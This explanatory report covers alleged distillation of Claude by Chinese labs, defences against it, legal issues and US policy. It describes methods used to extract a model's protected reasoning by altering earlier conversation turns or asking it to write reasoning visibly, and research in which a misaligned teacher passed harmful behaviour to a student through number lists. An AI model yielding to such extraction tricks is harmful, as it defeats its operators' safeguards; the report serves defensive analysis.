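Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards that a student model already has. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that training on ordinary, harmless examples made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Any lab that fine-tunes on harvested transcripts runs this risk, but it applies to fine-tuning in general, so Claude's answers may be no worse in this respect than answers written by employees.

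No known published safety test compares a Qwen model with and without training on Claude's answers. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That test involved a different company and compared finished models, so the difference could have come from any part of their training. Researchers could run a better test by fine-tuning an open-weight Qwen model on a teacher model's coding transcripts and measuring its refusals and dangerous abilities before and after.

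Evidence on other subjects partly supports Anthropic's claim about dangerous abilities. In *AgentArk* (2026), researchers had several copies of a model reason together, then trained single, often smaller models on the results. The trained models improved most on the kinds of problem they had trained on, and least on medical questions that depended mainly on factual knowledge.

The danger from coding transcripts is therefore clearer for hacking than for biology. Finding a weakness in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing a bug, and according to Uren, the letter's warning about Mythos Preview was specifically about cyber capabilities. Biological weapons require specialised knowledge that software transcripts don't contain. A student model may already have some of that knowledge from earlier training, and better reasoning could help it apply it, but Anthropic would need to publish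 its results to show how much difference this makes.

Kratsios also warned, according to Axios, that distillation can remove safeguards meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Chinese models must follow their government's rules on political subjects however their developers train them, so this problem would exist even without distillation.

A student can even pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A more worrying version used a teacher that researchers had trained to behave badly. Its student sometimes gave violent or harmful advice, although it too was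 trained only on numbers.

The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same parameters. When they do, training the student to copy any of the teacher's outputs also moves its parameters towards the teacher's, including those behind unrelated traits. When the researchers used a Qwen model as the student of an OpenAI model, the traits did not carry over. Claude and Qwen have different origins too, so Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, are unlikely to reach Qwen this way. The risk is greater if Alibaba's engineers trained one Qwen model on Claude's transcripts and then used it to teach others built from the same base, because any bad habits the first model had developed could spread through data that looked harmless.

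## How can a company stop its model from being copied this way?

A company can defend its model when a customer opens an account, when requests arrive and when the model writes its answer. Every defence has to leave the model useful to honest customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that this is especially hard because distillation has so many legitimate uses. Companies mostly try to make copying slower and more expensive.

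### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. In February, it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

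Checks like these make each fraudulent account more expensive. If they added $20 per account, an illustrative figure, the roughly 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter would have cost an extra $500,000. The text Claude wrote for those accounts would have cost roughly $70,000 to $1.1 million at resellers' prices, so the increase would be noticeable, but Alibaba could easily afford it. A proxy service could also spread the cost over all its customers.

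Identity checks at sign-up take honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and some of these customers have no document that the company accepts. The checks also don't stop the use of stolen API keys, because those keys belong to real customers' accounts. According to Uren, the resale market has already adapted to identity checks, including those that require a real person to appear.

### Finding copiers among the customers

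Once an account is open, the company can look for suspicious patterns in its traffic. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into categories, to spot attempts to extract Claude's abilities. In February, it said the typical signs were a huge volume of requests in a few areas, very repetitive wording and a focus on whatever is most valuable for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

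Many honest customers fit parts of this description. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that some AI companies, including OpenAI, sell tools that help business customers distil models with permission. A researcher who tests a model on thousands of similar questions also produces repetitive traffic.

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest customers if copiers are rare. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that a detector catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it flags 950 of the 1,000 copiers and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest customers. The share of flagged accounts that belong to copiers is

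$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.7\%$$

If the company banned every flagged account, more than nine in ten of the people it shut out would be innocent.

Evidence from linked accounts improves these odds enormously. Suppose the company can sort accounts into groups of 20 that share payment details or servers, that 1 group in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and that the detector makes its mistakes independently. In a copier's group, it will flag about 19 accounts. In an honest group, it will usually flag none. The company can then act only when several accounts in a group look suspicious:

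| Flags needed to act against a group of 20 | Copiers' groups caught, out of 1,000 | Honest groups caught, out of 999,000 | Share of caught groups that belong to copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1,000 | about 182,000 | 0.5% |
| at least 3 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| at least 5 | 1,000 | about 1 | 99.9% |

Real detectors do worse than this because their mistakes are not independent. If one engineer at an honest company triggers the detector by running a large test, 19 colleagues working on the same project may trigger it too. Someone still has to look at what a flagged group is doing. An unusual pattern shared across the group, such as the fixed instruction in the Alibaba case, is better evidence than the number of flags.

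### Blocking and banning

When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. According to its September report, it tries to trace suspicious activity to an organisation and act against the whole operation, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. This makes sense because proxy services quickly replace banned accounts, and each ban may warn the operator.

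The copier can keep collecting answers while the company investigates. A week's delay would give the copier about 4.5 million more exchanges at the average rate in Anthropic's letter, or about 21 million at the rate of the busiest day.

A company that is less certain can ask for identification before it bans anyone. In the example with a million accounts, suppose nine in ten of the honest customers it flagged complete the check. About 1,000 honest customers would then lose their accounts, compared with 9,990 if the company banned everyone it flagged. The check would also stop copiers who couldn't pass it.

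A company can also limit how much each account uses the model. On the campaign's busiest day, the operators averaged about 860 exchanges per account. A cap of 200 a day would have held the same 3,500 accounts to 700,000 exchanges, less than a quarter of that day's total. It would also have cut off a programmer whose coding agent makes 300 requests a day. A company can reduce this problem by starting new accounts on a low limit and raising it as they build up a normal history.

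Strong protection on one model can also push copiers towards another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, its best generally available model, and gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. To protect an ability, a company therefore has to guard every model that has it, and it still depends on its competitors to guard theirs.

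### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold full reasoning traces from customers because the traces are good training material. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, the API for Claude 4 models returns a summary of the reasoning, but customers pay for the full reasoning.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents this as a matter of safety as well as business. The company trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some a teacher's exact reasoning and others only summaries. The students given the exact reasoning did better, even after some reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). The result supports hiding the reasoning, at least for those subjects. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning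 Boundary*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, warns that studies conflict on how much distillation and reinforcement learning each improve reasoning. It is therefore hard to say how much a copier loses when the reasoning is hidden.

Hiding a model's reasoning is hard because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. Anthropic's API therefore returns a coded reference to the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. Some labs exploited this by changing the rest of the conversation so that Claude would reveal its earlier reasoning. OpenAI found a similar campaign against its own models, which began in early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or entering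 a database.

Anthropic tries to prevent this with "preserved thinking", which it introduced with Fable 5.1. When a conversation continues, the API checks whether anything before the reasoning has changed, including the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). If something has changed, the developer gets an error or Claude answers without its earlier reasoning, depending on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation, reasoning from some models also works only in the account that produced it.

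The check first applied only to new accounts, which for Fable 5.1 were those created from 31 August 2026. This spared existing customers the check, but it also let people with older fraudulent accounts keep using them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce the check for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a conversation, such as removing a tool they no longer need. Anthropic acknowledges this and offers other ways to make some of these changes, but developers may have to rewrite their software.

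O'Shei objects more broadly that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise their agents. A model's reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. If a developer can't see it, the agent may do more damage before anyone intervenes. A summary may reveal that an agent plans to delete a database but leave out the misunderstanding that led to the plan. Companies could reduce this harm by showing full reasoning to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

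Preserved thinking would probably not have stopped the method that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The operators had Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer, so they didn't need to recover anything hidden. To prevent that, Anthropic has to detect and block such requests, or train Claude to refuse them. It already had a detector for them in February, two months before the period covered by its letter, so the detector evidently didn't stop the campaign quickly. A stricter one could easily block requests from students and auditors, who often have good reason to ask a model to explain its steps.

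### Giving suspected copiers weaker answers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a more controversial measure, which is to "subtly alter responses" for customers suspected of malicious distillation. Companies would not tell these customers about the changes. According to SecureWorld, the suggested changes include less thorough reasoning, different but still correct ways of reaching an answer, and variations in style.

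Secretly giving a copier slightly worse answers has an advantage over closing the account, which the copier would notice at once and could replace with another. The copier may keep paying for the worse answers and even waste computing power training on them, while the company gains time to find the rest of the network.

An honest customer flagged by mistake also won't know that their answers have been made worse, and may blame the model or their own work. A company that wrongly bans someone will probably hear about it and can correct the mistake, but if it secretly weakens the answers instead, it may never learn that its detector was wrong. With the single-account detector in the earlier example, more than nine in ten of the customers who received weaker answers would be honest.

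Anthropic had tried something similar shortly before, when it launched Fable 5. Its safeguards identified requests about developing leading language models and made Claude's answers less effective without telling the user. Researchers and developers protested. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic apologised in June and made the safeguards visible, so that users would see when a less capable model, Opus 4.8, handled their request. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. It said hidden ones could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and had let it release the model sooner. It concluded that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff".

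The agencies' proposal targets suspicious accounts, while Anthropic's safeguards applied to anyone who asked about certain subjects. The agencies also want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. But a company can do that only if it knows who they are, and a small university group with an ordinary account may look like any other heavy user. Secretly weakening the model for that group could ruin its research by making the model seem less capable, or less dangerous, than it is.

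SecureWorld says any business that uses a model heavily may wonder whether it is getting the full version, now that the advice is public. The secrecy may also fail against copiers, since the agencies themselves say Chinese companies run sophisticated quality tests to detect such countermeasures.

Silently weakening the model's answers is therefore easiest to justify when a company has very good evidence against a whole network of accounts and expects a ban to achieve little. Changing the style or method of the answers is easier to justify than making the reasoning less thorough, because an honest customer flagged by mistake would still get a good answer. Weakening answers after a single flag would mostly harm customers who weren't copying the model.

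### Making answers harder to learn from

Researchers are trying to avoid this problem by giving everyone answers that are useful to read but poor for training. The field is called antidistillation. One of its main methods, Antidistillation Sampling, changes how the teacher chooses its next token. In simplified form, it replaces the teacher's probability $p(v)$ for each token $v$ with

$$q(v) \propto p(v) \, e^{\lambda d(v)}$$

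where $d(v)$ is an estimate of how much that token would harm a student trained on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose the teacher can continue with either of two correct phrases, which it would normally choose with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the second is worse for a student and $\lambda d$ is 1 for it and 0 for the first, the probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54. The reader still gets a correct phrase, but a student more often sees the one that teaches it less. Raising $\lambda$ protects the model more but also makes the teacher choose phrases it considers poor, so the quality of its answers eventually falls. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) addresses the same trade-off.

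Ma and colleagues cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% by rewriting the teacher's reasoning traces, while the teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, apparently because they learned the flawed reasoning better. That would make the method more useful against a lab like Qwen. However, final-answer accuracy doesn't measure everything readers want from the reasoning, such as an explanation that is easy to follow.

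A copier may also notice the changes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that making traces useless for training tends to leave visible flaws in the text. It looks for changes that are harder to detect, and student models trained on its altered traces still did worse than those trained on the originals.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues argue that researchers should test defences against a student, the model doing the copying, that adapts. They model copying as a contest in which the teacher, the model being copied, changes its answers as much as it can while keeping them useful, and the student gives more weight to the examples that teach it most. A defence that looks good against a student that learns equally from everything may look much weaker against one that adapts. They also derived a defence that needs little computation and suppresses the outputs most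 useful for training, but they stress that the qualities that make an answer useful often make it easier to imitate.

Watermarking doesn't prevent copying, but it can help prove it. A company makes its model slightly favour certain words in a pattern that readers won't notice, and a student trained on enough of the text may pick up the same preference. Suppose the pattern favours a secret half of the vocabulary. An ordinary model would choose from that half 50% of the time. If a suspect model does so for 52% of 10,000 tokens, the difference in standard deviations is

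$$z = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.25 / 10{,}000}} = 4$$

If each token were an independent choice, an ordinary model would score that high by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. The signal weakens if the student also trained on a lot of other text. If the excess were only 0.2 percentage points, the company would need a million tokens for the same result. It could afford that, especially with an open-weight model that it can run itself.

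Ma and colleagues also put a watermark in their rewritten traces and could detect it in student models trained on them, with almost no false alarms. A similar watermark in Claude's answers could provide evidence of whether Qwen was trained on them, which is what the Alibaba case most lacks. Anthropic has not published such a test. A watermark would show only that a model had learned from Claude's text, not who collected the text or whether the model's developer knew where it came from.

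### Have the defences worked?

Account bans alone didn't stop Alibaba's alleged traffic, which quickly moved to other accounts. Uren argues that the resale market will adjust to anything short of an outright ban because there is too much money in it.

Anthropic has since reported much better results. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says that, based on early evidence, distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more specific claim, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If that is what Anthropic measured, copiers may still be collecting plenty of final answers and code. Anthropic also can't count copying it doesn't detect, so the true reduction may be smaller.

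In an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tested, but real operators keep looking for new ones, as the lab that tried more than 12,000 different requests on Claude did.

Copying might still be useful even if defences cut its volume by 99%. That cut would reduce the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba to about 1.5 million, or 50,000 tasks at 30 exchanges each. Under the earlier assumptions, a weak student would find new solutions in about 33,000 of those tasks, more than twice the number of recordings that greatly improved Qwen3-32B's command-line skills. A student that could already do 60% of the tasks would find new solutions in only about 5,000.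 Defences that reduce the volume of copying may therefore do most to slow labs whose models are already close to Claude, and much less to stop weaker labs from catching up with those labs.

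## Is this kind of copying illegal, and is it unfair?

Whether the alleged campaign broke American law depends more on how the operators got access to Claude than on what they did with its answers. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) makes the same point about distillation in general.

By early December 2026, there was no public report that Anthropic had sued Alibaba or any other lab it had named. It announced no lawsuits when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had not accused its Chinese competitors of anything definitively illegal, although its references to fraudulent accounts come close.

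### Breach of contract

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models or reselling access, and whoever opened the accounts presumably accepted those terms. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground".

Anthropic would struggle most to show that Alibaba was a party to the contract. If a transfer station opened the accounts and sold Alibaba access, the station broke its agreement with Anthropic, but Alibaba may never have had one. Lawyers call this a lack of privity, and Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, lists it among the hurdles for contract claims. Anthropic could argue that the station acted as Alibaba's agent, or that Alibaba knowingly induced it to break the terms. Either argument would need evidence of what Alibaba and the station said to each other.

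Guan also mentions pre-emption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims. If nobody owns a copyright in Claude's answers, Alibaba could argue that Anthropic is using a contract to obtain a right that Congress chose not to grant. Anthropic would reply that its terms bind only its customers, whereas a copyright binds everyone.

Anthropic received at least some payment for the exchanges, so its financial complaint is that a better Qwen takes its customers. To recover those losses, it would have to prove that Claude's answers improved Qwen and that customers switched as a result.

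### Copyright

Copyright offers Anthropic very little help because it protects the work of human authors. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that an AI model's output qualifies only if a person contributed enough to it. Here, the people who contributed most directly were the operators who wrote the requests. Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, provided they obey the rules. Anthropic would therefore have to show that the answers were protected by copyright and that it had kept the rights to them.

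Copyright may well protect Claude's underlying software, but distillation doesn't copy that software. Monash Lens compares distillation to reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. In *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, American courts permitted reverse engineering of game consoles because the companies wanted to learn how the consoles worked, which copyright doesn't cover. The comparison depends on lawful access, which Anthropic says the operators didn't have. But unlawful access can't give Claude's answers copyright protection, so it matters mainly for other legal claims.

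Sokhansanj opposes changing the law to fill this gap because that would give AI companies control over what people do with text the companies didn't write.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Claude's parameters should easily qualify. But the operators saw only the answers Claude gave to its users, so it is much harder to identify a secret they obtained.

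If Claude contained a trade secret, the fake accounts would help Anthropic's case. The main federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, allows people to learn a secret by reverse engineering a product, but not by misrepresentation.

Lawyers disagree about whether a large enough collection of ordinary answers can count as a trade secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a bot collected more than 43 million quotes from a public life-insurance website in four days. A federal appeals court held that taking so many by machine could be misappropriation, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. Sarah Tishler, a partner at the law firm Beck Reed Riden, writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj thinks such a claim would very probably fail, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary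 database and alleged copying of software code.

Sokhansanj has the stronger argument. The appeals court reasoned that the website had invited people to look up as many quotes as a human could, and that using a robot went beyond that invitation. But Anthropic sells API access so that customers' software can send requests, so machine speed alone doesn't show that a customer went too far. The insurance quotes were also pieces of the database, so collecting enough of them rebuilt part of it, whereas collecting Claude's answers doesn't reproduce its parameters, however many are collected.

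Claude's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify as a trade secret, because Anthropic deliberately withholds it. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain the full private reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. The claim against Alibaba is weaker because its operators allegedly asked Claude to write out its reasoning in the visible answer, which a student or an auditor might also ask for.

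The closest American lawsuit ended without a ruling. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for medical professionals, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida and used dozens of manipulative prompts to make the AI reveal how it worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). That October, OpenEvidence dropped the suit because Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) describes the key issues as unanswered for now.

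A more recent ruling suggests how much evidence Anthropic would need before suing. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* covers a case in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets from a job candidate. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026. She found that xAI had alleged, at most, that OpenAI passively received the secrets, and had not ruled out innocent explanations. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees.

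Alibaba could also offer innocent explanations, such as that its engineers used Claude for ordinary coding or to check Qwen's answers, a common practice that Tishler calls validation. Validation and distillation both produce large numbers of structured requests, and a plaintiff has to show that the answers were used for training rather than testing.

A successful claim could also affect people who had nothing to do with the accounts. The federal law applies to anyone who uses a secret and has reason to know that someone took it improperly. Tishler's example is a start-up that builds on an open model and later learns that the developer distilled it from another lab's model in violation of that lab's terms. It's unclear how the law would treat such a company, but companies that build on open Qwen models have some reason to worry now that Anthropic's accusation is public.

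### Computer fraud

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits the alleged facts better. Anthropic would have to show that the operators had no permission to use Claude, not just that they used it for a forbidden purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who look up information they are allowed to see don't break this law just because their motive is improper. Sokhansanj concludes that breaching a company's terms is generally not enough to violate it.

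Getting around a ban is more serious, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba's traffic moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials into a public state website to extract protected records. The Alibaba case would be similar if it involved stolen API keys, but Anthropic has alleged only that proxy services in general use them.

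A written demand that Alibaba stop using Claude would strengthen this claim. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. Anthropic hasn't said whether it sent Alibaba such a demand. Without one, Alibaba could say that Anthropic had only banned some accounts that a reseller opened, although Anthropic's published rule against Chinese-owned companies would make this less convincing.

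### False identities and stolen cards

People who lie about who they are to get something of value may also commit fraud. Prosecutors could charge them with wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over the internet, and Anthropic could sue under state law. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to bring about a deal can be guilty even without intending to cause a financial loss, so paying for the exchanges would not necessarily protect the operators.

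Prosecutors would still have to show that the operators obtained property. The operators got computing time and text that Anthropic doesn't claim to own, which a defence lawyer would call a service, not property. To convict anyone at Alibaba, prosecutors would also have to prove who told the lies or who knew about them.

The only cards Anthropic mentions in connection with Alibaba are virtual ones, which are legal. Stolen cards would make a simpler case, because the cardholders would be obvious victims.

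### Suing a company in China

Even a strong legal claim might achieve little. Tishler told the New York Times that it would be "very challenging to address it through a U.S. court", because so much of the conduct happens abroad. Just Security makes a similar point about criminal charges against people in China.

The evidence would also be hard to get. The best proof that Qwen was trained on Claude's answers would be on Alibaba's servers, and Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without government approval. An American judge could penalise Alibaba for withholding evidence, but could not search its servers.

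Alibaba is easier to pursue in court than a small lab because it does business in the United States. If Alibaba lost a lawsuit and refused to pay, Anthropic could try to collect from its American assets. Those assets wouldn't include the depositary receipts that trade in New York, which belong to investors. To collect from assets in China, Anthropic would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment, which is far from certain.

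A lawsuit would also force Anthropic to reveal how it linked the accounts to Alibaba. Because Anthropic has these reasons not to sue, the absence of a lawsuit is only weak evidence that it doubts its case.

### Anthropic's own record

Many people found Anthropic's complaints hard to take seriously. After the February accusations, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) compared Anthropic to a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the same pier.

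The critics' best example is a lawsuit by authors who accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. Other claims continue, including a suit that music publishers belonging to Sony and Warner filed in late August, alleging "blatant" theft on a historic scale, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026).

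The authors' settlement concerned how Anthropic got the books. The court had already ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, an exception to copyright. According to Beck Reed Riden, the ruling rested partly on the lack of evidence that Claude reproduced the books for its users. The Alibaba case is more similar than either side tends to admit, because in both cases the training itself may be lawful and the clearest wrong is in how the company obtained the material.

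Anthropic's defenders reply that Alibaba's conduct was worse because it involved fraud. Just Security stresses that the February cases involved deliberately evading access controls through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The authors' case was about piracy, not false identities, so the difference is real, but it is smaller than it sounds. The false accounts were wrong largely because they denied Anthropic the chance to refuse, and downloading a pirated book denies its author the same chance.

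Contracts are a weaker basis for distinguishing the alleged copying of Claude from Anthropic's own use of authors' work. Anthropic's customers accept its terms, while most authors had no agreement with Anthropic that it could break, but this hardly counts in Anthropic's favor because it didn't ask them. Just Security also concedes that American labs often collected training data in ways that may have violated websites' terms, and Lichtenberg mentions a separate case against Anthropic over scraping Reddit.

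Direct competition is the strongest argument. If Alibaba used Claude to build a substitute for Claude, Anthropic loses a sale whenever a customer switches to Qwen. By contrast, few people would buy a chatbot instead of a particular novel. The distinction is less clear for programmers and commercial writers, whose work Claude can often do. But building a competing product is not wrong in itself, which is why the law permits reverse engineering.

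Just Security adds that authors can hold American labs responsible in American courts, while Chinese labs have faced almost no consequences. This is a good reason for the US government to step in, but it doesn't make the copying any worse.

None of this makes Anthropic's accusation false, and a company that has wronged others can still be a victim. Anthropic can consistently object to false accounts and to people who return after a ban. But it is in a much weaker position to object that Alibaba learned from expensive work without paying for it, as its phrase "massive subsidy" implies.

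### The argument that everyone does it

Chen and Zhang gave the fullest version of the Chinese argument in the Global Times on 25 June. Their main source, Tian Feng, defended distillation as common practice and said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", an image from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century economist who accused Britain of preaching free trade after growing rich behind tariffs. Applied to AI, it means that American labs built their models from other people's work and now want to stop Chinese labs from doing the same.

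Tian is right that distillation is common, and American companies do it to each other. Musk testified in his 2026 court case against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distil one another. But Tian defended only the technique, without addressing the use of thousands of accounts under false identities or offering evidence that Alibaba's data was lawful.

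The charge about motive is partly fair. Anthropic openly wants to slow China's progress in AI, and it asked for tighter chip controls in the same letter. But Chen and Zhang reported an expert's claim that Anthropic was using litigation to preserve a monopoly. That claim is odd, because there is no sign that Anthropic has sued any of these labs.

Tian also called for international rules that separate legitimate innovation from "malicious infringement". Anthropic makes much the same distinction between ordinary and illicit distillation, so the two sides disagree less about the principle than about whether Alibaba's conduct was legitimate.

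### Cheap models and the cost of building new ones

Copying can benefit the public even if the copier behaved badly. When a developer copies a leading model's skills into an open-weight model, universities and small businesses can run that model cheaply on their own computers. Sokhansanj argues that distillation, done safely and lawfully, can help prevent a few companies with the most computing power from dominating AI. He adds that the leading labs themselves relied on open-source software, published research and vast amounts of human writing. Even Kratsios, whose White House memo condemned the Chinese campaigns, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

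This argument applies only to the models that Alibaba releases openly, and some of its flagships are closed. Developers can also lawfully train on the outputs of good open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's. Much of the public benefit therefore doesn't depend on fraudulent accounts.

On the other side is the cost of building the original. Tishler cites a reported figure of more than $2 billion for GPT-5. A company earns such a sum back mainly while its model is better than the cheap alternatives. Suppose that a $2 billion model earns $200 million a month until a cheap rival matches it, a monthly figure invented for illustration. The company breaks even after

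$$\frac{\$2{,}000 \text{ million}}{\$200 \text{ million a month}} = 10 \text{ months}$$

Copying doesn't have to be very effective to hurt the company. The company makes $400 million if the rival needs a year to catch up, but if distillation saves the rival three months, the company loses $200 million and may not build the next model.

US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit, according to Tech Brew, which cites Bloomberg. Tech Brew contrasts this with Apple, which reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year to use Gemini to improve Siri. At resellers' prices, the text Claude wrote for the exchanges in Anthropic's September count would have cost less than $6 million. The gap gives some idea of what a leading lab could charge if nobody could get around its rules, though Apple is presumably paying for much more than training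 data.

So far there is little sign that copying has discouraged investment. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, well over a year after OpenAI began to complain publicly about distillation.

The incentive argument also applies to the people whose work Anthropic used. Writers have less reason to write books if they expect AI companies to take them without paying. Anyone who uses this argument to support legal protection for Anthropic's investment should be willing to protect the writers' investment too.

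A more consistent approach would let developers learn from both books and other models' answers, but punish those who pirate, use false identities or evade bans to get them. Sokhansanj recommends something close to this for distillation. Under this approach, Anthropic would have a good claim against whoever ran the accounts, but little claim over Qwen itself.

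## What has the US government done, and how has China replied?

By early December 2026, the US government had publicly accused Alibaba of distilling American models but did not appear to have punished the company for doing so. Alibaba faced other US measures over alleged military ties and over chips, and disputed both. Two bills in Congress would punish distillation directly, but neither appeared to have become law.

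### April: a warning without penalties

Kratsios sent his memo of 23 April to the heads of federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls it the first major American response to AI companies' complaints about Chinese copying. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios promised to tell American AI companies who was trying to copy their models and how, to help the companies coordinate, and to work with them on better defences. On penalties, he promised only to "explore a range of measures".

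According to Axios, Kratsios also warned that labs relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations" because companies would get better at detecting it. Better detection could slow a lab's next model, but it can't remove what a finished model has already learned.

On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Anthropic had accused the same three labs in February. Alibaba was not among them, although the alleged copying described in Anthropic's letter had begun two days before the warning. Some of the people who supply Chinese labs with accounts work outside China, so the United States needs other governments' help to disrupt them.

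President Trump was due in Beijing in mid-May, and Axios noted that the memo could complicate the visit. That may be one reason the administration issued a warning and left penalties for later. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank policy memo, points out that Kratsios did not say which legal powers the government would use against the labs, or how chip controls fitted in.

### June: orders against Alibaba and Anthropic

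The Pentagon decided on 8 June to put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, as Frontado (2026) reported in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*. Since 30 June 2026, American law has barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with companies on the list. The listing does not freeze Alibaba's assets or stop other Americans from doing business with it. Alibaba's lawsuit against the listing is about military ties, so a court could decide it without considering whether anyone copied Claude.

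On 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models to keep them from foreign military intelligence users. Anthropic contested the restrictions, and the department had lifted them by 1 July.

Fighting this order was consistent with asking for the government's help in the letter, and both positions suited Anthropic's business. Anthropic wanted the government to keep chips from its Chinese competitors and punish them for copying Claude, whereas the order stopped Anthropic from selling its best models to customers.

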